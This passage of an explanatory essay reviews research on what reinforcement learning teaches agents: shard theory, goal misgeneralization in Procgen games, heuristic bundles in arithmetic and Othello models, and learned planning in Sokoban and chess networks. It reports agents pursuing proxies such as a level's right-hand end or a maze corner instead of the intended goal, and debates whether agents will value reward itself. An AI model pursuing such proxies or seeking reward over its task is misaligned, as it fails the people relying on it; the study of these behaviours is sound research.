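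But the glitch is an extreme case, and the result depends heavily on how well the agent already plays. If it had a 99% chance of choosing each correct action, it would complete the sequence in about one attempt in 20, and training would soon reinforce it. LawrenceC expects existing techniques to remove many of the worst exploration problems in a similar way, by first training a network on large amounts of data or by having it imitate people. The real AlphaStar had similar help. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, its policy received a summary of a strategy sampled from human games, such as the order in which a player constructed buildings. This leads an agent to strategies that people have used, but it wouldn't help much with a glitch that nobody had found.

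### Do broad tasks remove the proxies?

LawrenceC's second answer is about the breadth of training. An agent trained on one game can do well by pursuing something that merely accompanies the reward there, such as the right-hand end of the level. As developers add tasks, fewer of these proxies still match the reward. If a thousand proxies fit the first task and each further task rules out half of those that remain, about one is left after ten more tasks. LawrenceC concludes that training should increasingly favour agents that directly pursue a representation of the reward.

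This is a good argument against a single proxy that the agent uses everywhere, but it is much weaker against shards. An agent can use one proxy in mazes, another in StarCraft and a third when writing sonnets, and match the reward in all of them. Adding a task doesn't eliminate this arrangement if the agent can tell the tasks apart. It does make the arrangement harder to sustain, because the network has to learn more proxies and tasks that mix the contexts will expose conflicts between them. Broad training should therefore produce shards that apply more widely, but concluding that it produces a single shard for reward is a further step.

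Turner agrees that people should consider whether agents will pursue reward, but objects to treating this as the default. He argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied reward, such as finishing the task, so training on many tasks also favours agents that care about doing those tasks. He does not think longer training would make these agents converge on pursuing reward, because real agents never try everything. An AI that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself, and a person who knows what addictive drugs do can decline to try them. In the discussion beneath LawrenceC's post, Turner put the chance that agents will base their decisions mainly on something very close to reward at roughly 2–5%, and the chance that they will value reward at least somewhat for its own sake at about 60%.

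He has since weakened one part of the case. In 2022 he thought it unlikely that an agent early in its training would have thoughts about reward for the algorithm to strengthen. In 2025 he wrote that he hadn't realised a language model could already have such thoughts from its earlier training on text, and that reinforcement learning might well strengthen them. This concession doesn't contradict his basic account of the update, but that account no longer gives much reassurance about what such a model will learn. In a 2026 forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one contributor accepts that shard theory describes the decisions of current language models fairly well, but expects it to stop doing so as systems become more intelligent and reflective.

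### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Bundles of heuristics can keep scaling only if many crude rules can add up to a precise skill. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a clear example in four language models, the largest being Llama3-70B. They gave the models arithmetic problems with two numbers, such as 226 − 68. To find the parts of the network that produced the answer, they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed.

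In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to get the arithmetic right. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and others responded to features such as whether the first number was even. Each neuron slightly raised the scores of some possible answers. A rule for the range 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates, and a rule favouring numbers that end in 8 would then leave only 158, 168 and 178. A few more rules can single out 158, although none of them performs the subtraction.

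Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as following at least one such rule. When they disabled all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the sums it covered fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. Other rules evidently compensated for much of the damage. But they chose the types of rule by eye and counted a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped with the rule's pattern by more than 60%, so the 91% figure reflects a fairly loose fit.

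They also followed another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, through training. The rules accumulated gradually. At earlier stages, the rules that lasted to the end already accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' combined effect. At every stage they examined, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero. There was no sign that a general method for arithmetic replaced the rules before training ended.

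The models are old by the standards of 2026, and they had to answer at once, without writing out any steps. They also treated each number up to some limit as a single symbol, which made it harder to use the column-by-column method that children learn. They had learned arithmetic by predicting text rather than from reward. The study supports the general idea that networks can build a skill from partial rules, but it didn't test the reward-driven updates that shard theory depends on.

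### Othello: rules on top of a world model

Othello-GPT, a network introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), used rules in a different way. It learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. After training on 20 million random games, the network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test whether it had memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. On games that began with the fourth, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

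Later work showed that the network keeps track of the board and then uses this internal board to find legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 forum post by Jennifer Lin and colleagues, who found neurons that act as rules at both stages. One neuron helps update the board when a player has just moved to square A4 and the next two squares in the line are occupied. Others each respond to a pattern that makes a particular move legal. Lin and colleagues called the result a bag of heuristics.

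Singh and colleagues tried to find out how much of the network works like this. They fitted short decision trees, each a sequence of at most four questions about the board, to the activity of individual neurons. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. They then switched off the neurons that responded to one pattern and measured the probability the network gave to a move that this pattern made legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the move legal. This tenfold difference is strong evidence that the rules work as described. But in over 90% of cases the probability did not fall that far, so the network must have other ways of recognising the move. Singh and colleagues think it combines rules with more distributed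 mechanisms.

Othello-GPT thus has a world model and many rules that read from it, but this isn't evidence that it plans, because its task is to name legal moves, not good ones, and legality depends only on the current board. The arithmetic models didn't have to look ahead either. Both cases show how well rules can work when the current situation already determines the answer, as it does for many steps in a long task. Chess networks test more directly whether rules can replace look-ahead.

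### Why novelty matters more than length

Length by itself isn't a special problem for heuristics. If a policy has an independent 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, it has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. At 0.01%, the error rate of Othello-GPT's top choices, that rises to about 6,900 steps. Better heuristics therefore let an agent complete longer tasks. The same calculation applies to a planner that makes occasional mistakes.

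Length can still hurt performance indirectly if the situation becomes harder to track. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT assigns to illegal moves rises during a game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This measure is stricter than the 0.01% figure, which counts only cases where the most probable move is illegal. Even so, the network performs quite well over a full-length game.

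Novelty can do far more damage over the same number of moves. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, who also ran the detour tests on the taxi networks. Vafa's team compared the Othello network trained on random games with one trained on real championship games, and replaced a small fraction of the moves with other legal ones. The championship network then produced mostly invalid games, but the network trained on random play did not. Length can't explain the difference, because an Othello game has at most 60 moves in either case. Variety may not explain all of it, because the championship network also had far fewer games to learn from.

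A bundle of rules can handle many combinations the agent has never met, but it can fail when a combination changes which action is right. Suppose the delivery robot should normally turn right, but should turn left if either door A or door B is blocked. If both are blocked, the cleaners have also closed the left-hand corridor, so the robot should turn right. Let its scores favour the right turn by 1, and let each blocked door add 2 to the left turn. With one door blocked, the left turn is ahead by 1 and the robot takes it 73% of the time. With both blocked, the left turn is ahead by 3 and the robot takes it 95% of the time, so it is most confident in the case it gets wrong. No other choice of weights for the two doors gets all the cases right.

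The robot needs a separate rule for both doors together. A deep network can learn one, but even 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and training can strengthen the right rule only if the relevant combination comes up. Turner's point about the glitch rests on the same limit. Updates come only from what has happened, so training can't select a strategy that the agent has never tried or correct its response to a combination it has never encountered.

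More varied training fills in more of these combinations, so a bundle of heuristics can keep improving for a long time. But adding rules isn't always enough, as the arithmetic models show. Nikankin and colleagues expected the models to fail on sums that too few rules covered, but the sums the models got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average than those they got right. The models failed on these sums because the rules' combined contribution to the correct answer was too weak.

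A planner that had never met the two blocked doors together could still handle them by predicting that the left-hand corridor would be closed and choosing the other one. But its world model also comes from experience, so if the planner has learned what each blocked door means separately and nothing about the cleaners, it will turn left too.

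## What the Procgen agents learned

Small networks are easier to examine than language models, and much of the evidence about what reward teaches an agent comes from networks that play Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games from OpenAI. A program generates the levels of each game, so agents can always be tested on new ones (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). This matters because agents memorise a surprising amount. Some needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they played new levels about as well as familiar ones.

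Langosco and colleagues altered three of the games, trained agents on 100,000 levels of each with PPO, then tested them on levels that differed in one respect. Their network passes a 64-by-64-pixel picture through 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every place in the picture. The network is feed-forward, so it processes each picture in a single pass and carries nothing over from one move to the next.

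### Three misleading clues

In CoinRun, when the coin was moved, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end of the level, avoiding enemies, saws and chasms. In training, the coin had always been beside the wall at that end. Either "run to the right" or "run to the wall" would explain this behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

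PPO trains a *critic* alongside the policy to predict how much reward will follow from each situation. In CoinRun, the critic's prediction was highest just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. An agent that searched for the situations its critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or turned back. The policy had evidently learned another way to choose actions, which a rule for moving right describes well.

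In the first maze experiment, a mouse was trained to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. In another version, the mouse learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so its choice depended more on colour than on shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduces this preference in much smaller mazes without dead ends.

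In the third game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to get the keys shown in its inventory display in the top-right corner of the screen. A planner with an accurate model of the game would have predicted that it couldn't pick those up. A planner with a poor model might have made the same mistake, but a rule for approaching anything that looks like a key is a simpler explanation.

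Langosco and colleagues don't claim to have found a learned search procedure in any of these agents, and they say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

### How much variety it takes

Varying the coin's position in training made CoinRun agents rely less on the misleading clue. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much less likely to miss it at test, and larger shares helped further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of each level, and the agent still learned to find coins anywhere. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to go for the coin by continuing to train on levels with moved coins, although it received no information about reward on those levels.

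The mouse's reliance on the corner of the maze was more persistent. Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could appear from a single square up to 16 by 16 squares. The mouse got better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze, but it still used the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the corner maze and the keys-and-chests game and used a similar network. Ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated the goal from its proxy. In a third game, where the proxy was a dish that the cheese usually sat on, about 1% was enough. They point out that Langosco's team had tried no share between zero and 2% in CoinRun, so the 2% figure is not a general threshold.

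Rare exceptions may have no effect. If the cheese is away from the corner in only 1% of levels, a mouse that ignores the cheese and goes to the corner can still get 99% of the possible reward. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy with the wrong goal can pass as good enough if the share of such levels is no larger than the shortfall in reward that training tolerates.

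Their remedy is to train more often on levels where the agent's reward falls furthest below the best possible. In the corner maze, every version of this method they tried worked when only 1% of levels separated the two goals. The most flexible version, when given the best possible score for each level, worked in all three games at every nonzero share of such levels they tested, down to one in 100,000. When it had to estimate the best score, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests game. What these agents pursue therefore depends heavily on which mistakes training exposes, which would be true of a planner as well as a bundle of heuristics.

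### Inside the maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project supervised by Turner, examined one of Langosco's maze networks. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares of mazes up to 25 by 25. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse went to it in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others.

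They looked for a pattern in about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose. Each of these has what they call a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time, which removes a little over a third of the errors. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese if the cheese was

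- close to the top-right corner in a straight line,
- few steps from the decision square, and
- close to the decision square in a straight line.

Cheese just behind a wall may be close in a straight line but a long walk away, and a mouse that planned its route should care only about the walk. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance helped to predict the mouse's choice even after they accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that the sight of nearby cheese attracts the mouse. The effect is small, since the model's predictions were still right 81.7% of the time without this distance. They also fitted the model to 13 of Langosco's networks, each trained with a different region for the cheese, and in four of them straight-line distance had either no effect or the opposite effect.

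They then looked for a representation of the cheese's position inside the network. About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 *channels*, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the screen. By eye, they found 11 channels that were active at the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the channels' activity with the activity of the same channels in a different maze. The network's preferred move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choice mainly, though not only, through the position of the cheese.

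Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse by changing one of the network's 32,768 numbers at that stage. When they set a number in one of the 11 channels to +5.5, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. It was harder to send the mouse to places far from its usual path to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

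Another method changed the two tendencies separately. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from the network's activity as the mouse moved. The mouse then often behaved as if there were no cheese. They also recorded how the activity changed when they opened a path to the extreme top-right corner, and adding that difference made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. Both edits still worked when applied together. But adding the cheese difference didn't make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make it less likely to head for the corner.

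These edits are good evidence that the network represents its target's position in a form that other parts of the network use. They are weaker evidence about how the network chooses a move. A route planner would also go to the wrong place if someone changed the cheese's position on its map, and would ignore cheese it couldn't see.

### Several goals or one trade-off?

Turner reads the results as evidence for shards. On his account, the network has learned at least two goals, cheese and corner, and the situation determines how strongly each one influences the mouse. He also uses the results to argue against the view that training selects a goal that maximises reward and that the network's built-in biases only break ties between equally good goals.

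That idea seems to work for the network trained with cheese only in the corner square, since a mouse could get full reward there by going to either the cheese or the corner. It fails for the network trained with cheese in the 5 by 5 region. If 15 squares of the region are free, the cheese is equally likely to be on any of them, and the path to the corner crosses five, then a mouse that walked to the corner and stopped would find the cheese only a third of the time, so going to the corner doesn't maximise reward in training. A mouse that had learned only to go to the cheese would maximise reward, but it wouldn't leave cheese behind in the test mazes, as the trained mouse did in over a quarter of them.

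A policy that combines heading for the top right with going to the cheese when it is near earns nearly full reward in training. Turner's argument therefore counts against the idea that training selects among simple, single goals. It doesn't show that the policy as a whole was bad at getting reward in training, because the mouse found the cheese in nearly every training episode. In the online discussion of the results, another participant doubted that anyone held the view Turner was attacking, arguing that a network's built-in biases clearly do more than break ties.

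It is harder to tell whether an agent drawn to both the cheese and the corner has two goals. A planner with one fixed scoring rule can also choose differently in different situations. Suppose it gives 10 points for cheese and 8 for the corner, and subtracts half a point per step. If the corner is 10 steps away, it is worth 3 points. The planner then goes to the cheese if it is 6 steps away, where it is worth 7 points, but to the corner if the cheese is 16 steps away, where it is worth only 2.

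Mini and colleagues' data give some reason to prefer Turner's reading to this simple planner. The planner should take the cheese more often when the corner is further from the decision square, but that distance alone predicted the mouse's choice no better than always guessing "cheese". The most useful predictor was the distance between the cheese and the corner. Without it, the predictive model's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 75.9%. We would expect this if reward had strengthened cheese-seeking mainly in the part of the maze where the mouse found cheese during training. A planner with a more complicated scoring rule could still reproduce the pattern.

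Two studies from 2026 make the evidence less one-sided. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) followed a similar network as it learned to find cheese in a grid with no inner walls. In the run the paper illustrates, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The mouse first moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the corner by a route that passed through the cheese if possible, and finally it went straight to the cheese. It stopped mixing corner-seeking with cheese-seeking as it trained on levels that kept penalising the mixture. Langosco's mouse never had that kind of training, because its cheese was always near the corner.

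Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether maze agents have consistent preferences in choices they have never faced. They trained 108 agents to find one coloured shape, or one and then another, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they gave every object a single score and assumed that the agent chooses A over B with probability

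P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs that Brown and Young had held back. Training did not require consistent preferences, since the agents had only one object to look for at a time, so the result counts against the view that such agents are a jumble of unrelated reactions. However, Brown and Young calculated each preference over 100 different mazes, which averages out any effect of how near the objects were. An agent could prefer red crosses to blue rings overall and still take whichever was closer in most mazes, so the result is compatible with the distance effects in the cheese network.

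They also found that agents trained to look for one object and then another kept some preference for features of the first. Shape tended to matter more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco found with the yellow gem, so it is risky to predict from one experiment which feature an agent will follow.

### Was the network too weak?

In the discussion of the maze results, a reader asked Turner whether a larger network, a different architecture or more training might produce an explicit route-finding algorithm. Turner thought this was basically ruled out unless the architecture changed quite a bit, because search is awkward to represent in a deep convolutional network. But he rejected the suggestion that the network was too weak for the task. It found the cheese in nearly every training episode, and a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer learned to find it too. He had also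 watched the network play before analysing it, and thought it looked very capable.

The reader proposed a test with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model and uses it to train its policy. He offered even odds that such an agent would find the cheese in over 90% of test mazes. Turner said this would somewhat surprise him, and that over 99% would surprise him very much. He added that the outcome wouldn't settle much about shard theory for language models, which were then the most capable systems. Those models often used PPO or a variant, and he thought they improved largely through more data and parameters rather than more elaborate reinforcement learning. He also argued that agents made of shards can weigh consequences without searching for one fixed objective.

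That last point is fair, and it answers the objection to shard theory. But Turner's answer about architecture makes the maze network weaker evidence on the planning claim. If search is hard to build in this kind of network, its absence is little evidence of what the same training would produce in a network that could search more easily. And a task may not reward planning even when the network is far stronger than the task requires.

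### What the games demand

Cobbe and colleagues designed Procgen so that success depends mainly on recognising what is on the screen and responding with the right movements. They also minimised the need for memory, and networks with memory do about as well as those without. In the standard maze and key games, the whole level is visible. CoinRun gives the agent slightly less information, because a single frame doesn't show which way an enemy is moving.

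Mistakes in the maze also reduce the reward only slightly. If the mouse goes ten squares down a dead end and comes back, it loses 20 steps. Langosco's team trained with a discount factor of 0.999, so the detour reduces the reward by about 2% (0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98). In their game with keys and chests, fetching an unnecessary key wastes time but never makes a chest impossible to open. Mistakes are more serious in CoinRun, where hitting an obstacle ends the level, but the agent can avoid most obstacles by jumping at the right moment, without working out a long sequence of moves.

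The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one path between any two squares and the mouse never has to compare two routes to the same place. Laidlaw and colleagues measured look-ahead using the average result of each action when the player moves at random afterwards. After a wrong turn, every path to the cheese leads back through the junction, so a randomly wandering mouse is more likely to reach the cheese in the time left if it starts with the right turn. Always making the move with the best average result therefore leads straight to the cheese, with no planning beyond one step. The network still has to identify the right branch from the picture. It could do this by finding dead ends and extending them square by square, which applies a local rule repeatedly without comparing plans.

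The network's structure also limits how far it can search. It has the same 15 layers for every move, whether the mouse is in a straight corridor or at the hardest junction in the maze, and it can't save a half-finished calculation for the next move. A network can do some look-ahead within a single pass, but this structure leaves little room for a long search, and a path through a 25 by 25 maze can be over 100 squares long.

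The Procgen agents are useful evidence on whether reward produces a single target, and the maze network suggests that it need not. They hardly test the planning claim, because search offered little advantage on their tasks and their network had little capacity for it. A better test would use a puzzle with mistakes the player can't undo, such as pushing a Sokoban box into a corner, and a network that can continue a calculation from one move to the next.

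## Networks that learned to look ahead

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and a box against an outer wall can slide along the wall but never leave it. Suppose one box and one target are against the top wall, and another box and target are in the middle of the floor. If the player pushes the middle box onto the target at the wall, perhaps because that target is nearer, the box already at the wall can never reach the remaining target.

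The reward heavily penalises this mistake. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), the agent lost 0.1 points per step and gained 1 point for each box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. The wrong push earns a point at once but forfeits 11 later, as much as the agent would lose by wasting 110 steps. A wrong turn in the Procgen maze reduced the mouse's reward very little.

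Looking one step ahead doesn't help much in Sokoban either. An agent that moves at random after its first push will almost certainly jam a box, so a good first push and one that makes the puzzle unsolvable lead to nearly the same average result.

### A network with time to think

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban from reward alone, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The network has three layers, each with 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and it carries the results over to the next move. The maze network could not repeat its layers before a move or carry results from one move to the next.

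After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of levels it hadn't seen before. Three other networks, whose structure imitated parts of a planning algorithm, solved between 56% and 84%. Two ordinary feed-forward networks solved 92% and 96%. A network with a memory that didn't follow the layout of the board solved only 74%, so memory alone doesn't explain the 99% result.

If a system plans, extra time should help it. Guez and colleagues made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, and it solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. Taufeeque and colleagues measured a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps, and found that levels which needed more thinking time tended to have longer solutions. On the levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

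The agent also sometimes walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. By the reward figures above, a four-step circle loses 0.4 points, so one circle per level is worthwhile if it prevents one 11-point mistake every 27 levels. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such circles on medium levels, most of them in the first few steps. When they made the agent stand still for six steps first, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent followed its original route for at least 30 steps afterward in at least 60% of levels. A few circles may be accidents, but these results are hard to explain unless the network uses the time to calculate something.

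### Reading the plan

None of this shows what the network computes. Bush and colleagues point out that a complicated set of heuristics might also improve with more time. They therefore looked inside a network of the same design for evidence that it forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them, which is how they define planning.

To find the plans, they trained *probes*, which are simple formulas that predict a particular fact from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that a layer held for that square and had just 160 adjustable parameters, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle by itself. It still did far better than a probe given the contents of the square instead of the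 network's activity.

Together, the predictions for all the squares look like a map of arrows, which usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of actions, with one entry for the next action, one for the action after that, and so on. Probes for such a list did only slightly better than their baseline, even though each had 64 times as many parameters.

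The evidence for evaluation is less systematic. In several examples, the map first shows a short route that a wall or another box makes impossible, and then a longer one that works. In others, the network reassigns boxes to different targets. On average over 1,000 levels, the maps became more accurate while the agent stood still. This fits a process that corrects bad plans, but one that only filled in missing arrows could produce the same result.

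The evidence that plans guide actions comes from editing the plans. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, which the agent normally solved by the short route. They then changed the network's activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. When they edited the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels that tested its own path and 80.6% of levels that tested the path of a box. With random edits of similar strength, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

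Those levels were simple and made by hand. Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more precise edit on difficult levels. They changed the planned direction of a box, and the agent's action changed to match in 49.3% of cases. The edit often failed when the new direction would have jammed the box. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if it worked for at least one other direction that didn't obviously jam the box. The map therefore strongly influences the next move, but other information in the network can override it.

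The plans also extend far ahead. The probe for boxes correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. A typical level in the training set takes about 30 steps to solve, so the network often represents the whole solution.

Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not search. Their definition of search requires selecting the plan with the highest predicted value, and they couldn't find a value for each plan in the network's activity. The levels where the network needed more thinking time also didn't match those where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions.

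### How the network builds a route

A year later, a partly overlapping team worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They inspected all 96 of the network's channels and found that 59 store future moves, which they call *path channels*. If the channel for "box moves right" is strongly active at a square, the network plans to push a box to the right from that square.

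The network draws a route in several stages:

1. **It starts at both ends.** The first weights that process the picture activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. **It extends the route.** Other weights copy this activity to the neighbouring square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Separate weights add turns, but these are weaker, so a route continues straight on until something stops it.
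3. **It stops at obstacles.** Walls produce negative activity in the path channels, which prevents a route from running through them. Similar signals stop it at boxes and targets.
4. **It prunes dead ends.** The weights that extend a route also carry negative activity back along it, which erases the last few squares and lets another branch grow.
5. **It settles conflicts.** Where two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, each direction suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

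Other channels compute the path the agent must walk to make these pushes and extract its next move. The network also has separate short-term and long-term channels, because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is done.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these stages by interfering with them. In one large level, a route growing backwards from the target went up, turned right and hit a wall. Negative activity then spread back from the wall, and the network tried another branch, which worked. When the researchers forced activity near the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad branch and drew a route through the wall. In another level, which had two equally good routes, the researchers removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes stayed active.

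Taufeeque and colleagues also measured how much the agent depends on its stored plans. At each step, they cleared what the 59 path channels had carried over, but let the network recalculate their activity from the current picture. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced it by 10.5%. The difference isn't mainly due to the number of channels, since clearing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. But the 10.5% drop is not negligible, and the researchers think some of the other channels store information for move-selection heuristics.

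The detailed analysis covers one network. Four others, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and similar weights for extending routes, and most showed the same pattern of competition.

### A search made of rules

Taufeeque and colleagues say their network answers the question of whether learned optimisers exist in agents. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a mesa-optimiser, and it needs both an internal search and an explicit objective. The new findings are good evidence for the search, since the network learned from reward to generate alternative routes, reject those that fail and select among the rest.

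The case for an explicit objective is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels themselves resemble a value function, an estimate of how good each move is. Targets produce positive activity, obstacles produce negative activity, and the network takes the route with the stronger activity. This would explain why the 2024 search found no separate value attached to each plan. But the activity leaves out part of the training reward, a penalty of 0.1 points per step. A longer route should therefore get a lower value, but it doesn't.

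The agent usually takes the shorter route anyway, because the network favours whichever route connects first, and in ordinary play that is nearly always the shorter one. If both ends of a route grow by one square at a time, a route of 8 squares is complete after 4 rounds. A route of 12 squares would need 6, but the shorter one suppresses it before then. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When each had two squares missing, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one.

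The network has other built-in biases. Long straight stretches produce stronger activity than turns, which is why the longer route won when both had two squares left. The weights also differ by direction, which settles some ties. Taufeeque and colleagues found that slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, sometimes changed the chosen plan for no good reason. They can't yet explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another.

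Each part of this search is close to a heuristic. "If a box is due to move right onto this square, plan to move it right again" is a local rule, and the network applies it everywhere on the board. The comparison comes from many such rules acting together. Larger levels show how much the search depends on the strength of these rules. Activity fades along a route, and the network fails on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend routes by 1.2, it solved zigzags up to 25 by 25. A textbook search algorithm would not need this adjustment, but the improvement is further evidence that the network repeats a general procedure and hasn't memorised solutions.

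This result weakens the objection that small training steps might never lead to search. The weights for competition between routes took shape within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps, less than 1% of the total. A rule that extends a route by one square probably helps in easy levels even without the rest of the search, so training could have strengthened it first. But the result also fits the view of shard theorists, who expect reward to strengthen local pieces of computation. Here such pieces combined into a planner.

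### Look-ahead in chess networks

Sokoban networks have only about 1.3 million parameters, and researchers trained them mainly to study planning. Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess engine whose network has 109 million parameters. The engine normally combines the network with a tree search, but the network alone can also choose a move in a single pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

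Researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn must take it, and then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should represent something about h4 before it chooses the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this by replacing the network's activity on one square with its activity from a slightly different position. Doing this in a middle layer to the square of the player's second move reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average across the puzzles, by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Apart from the square of the first move and the square they had altered to create the different position, no other square had an average effect greater than a fall from 50% to 37%. They also found a connection that carries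 information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this connection to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A simple probe predicted the square of the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead along one line of play in difficult positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines, which they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and that it considers more than one line. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

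But look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer produced the right move and the last layer replaced it with a wrong one. The signs of look-ahead were still there. Probes could predict the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, and cutting the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found made the correct move less likely.

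Most of these lost solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. When they edited the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously lost. The effect was not limited to lost solutions. The edited network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had got right in another set, and it failed some puzzles that it had solved before. The result is still good evidence that the preference for safety causes many of the failures. This preference presumably works well in ordinary games, but it can outweigh a correct calculation in the rare position that calls for a sacrifice.

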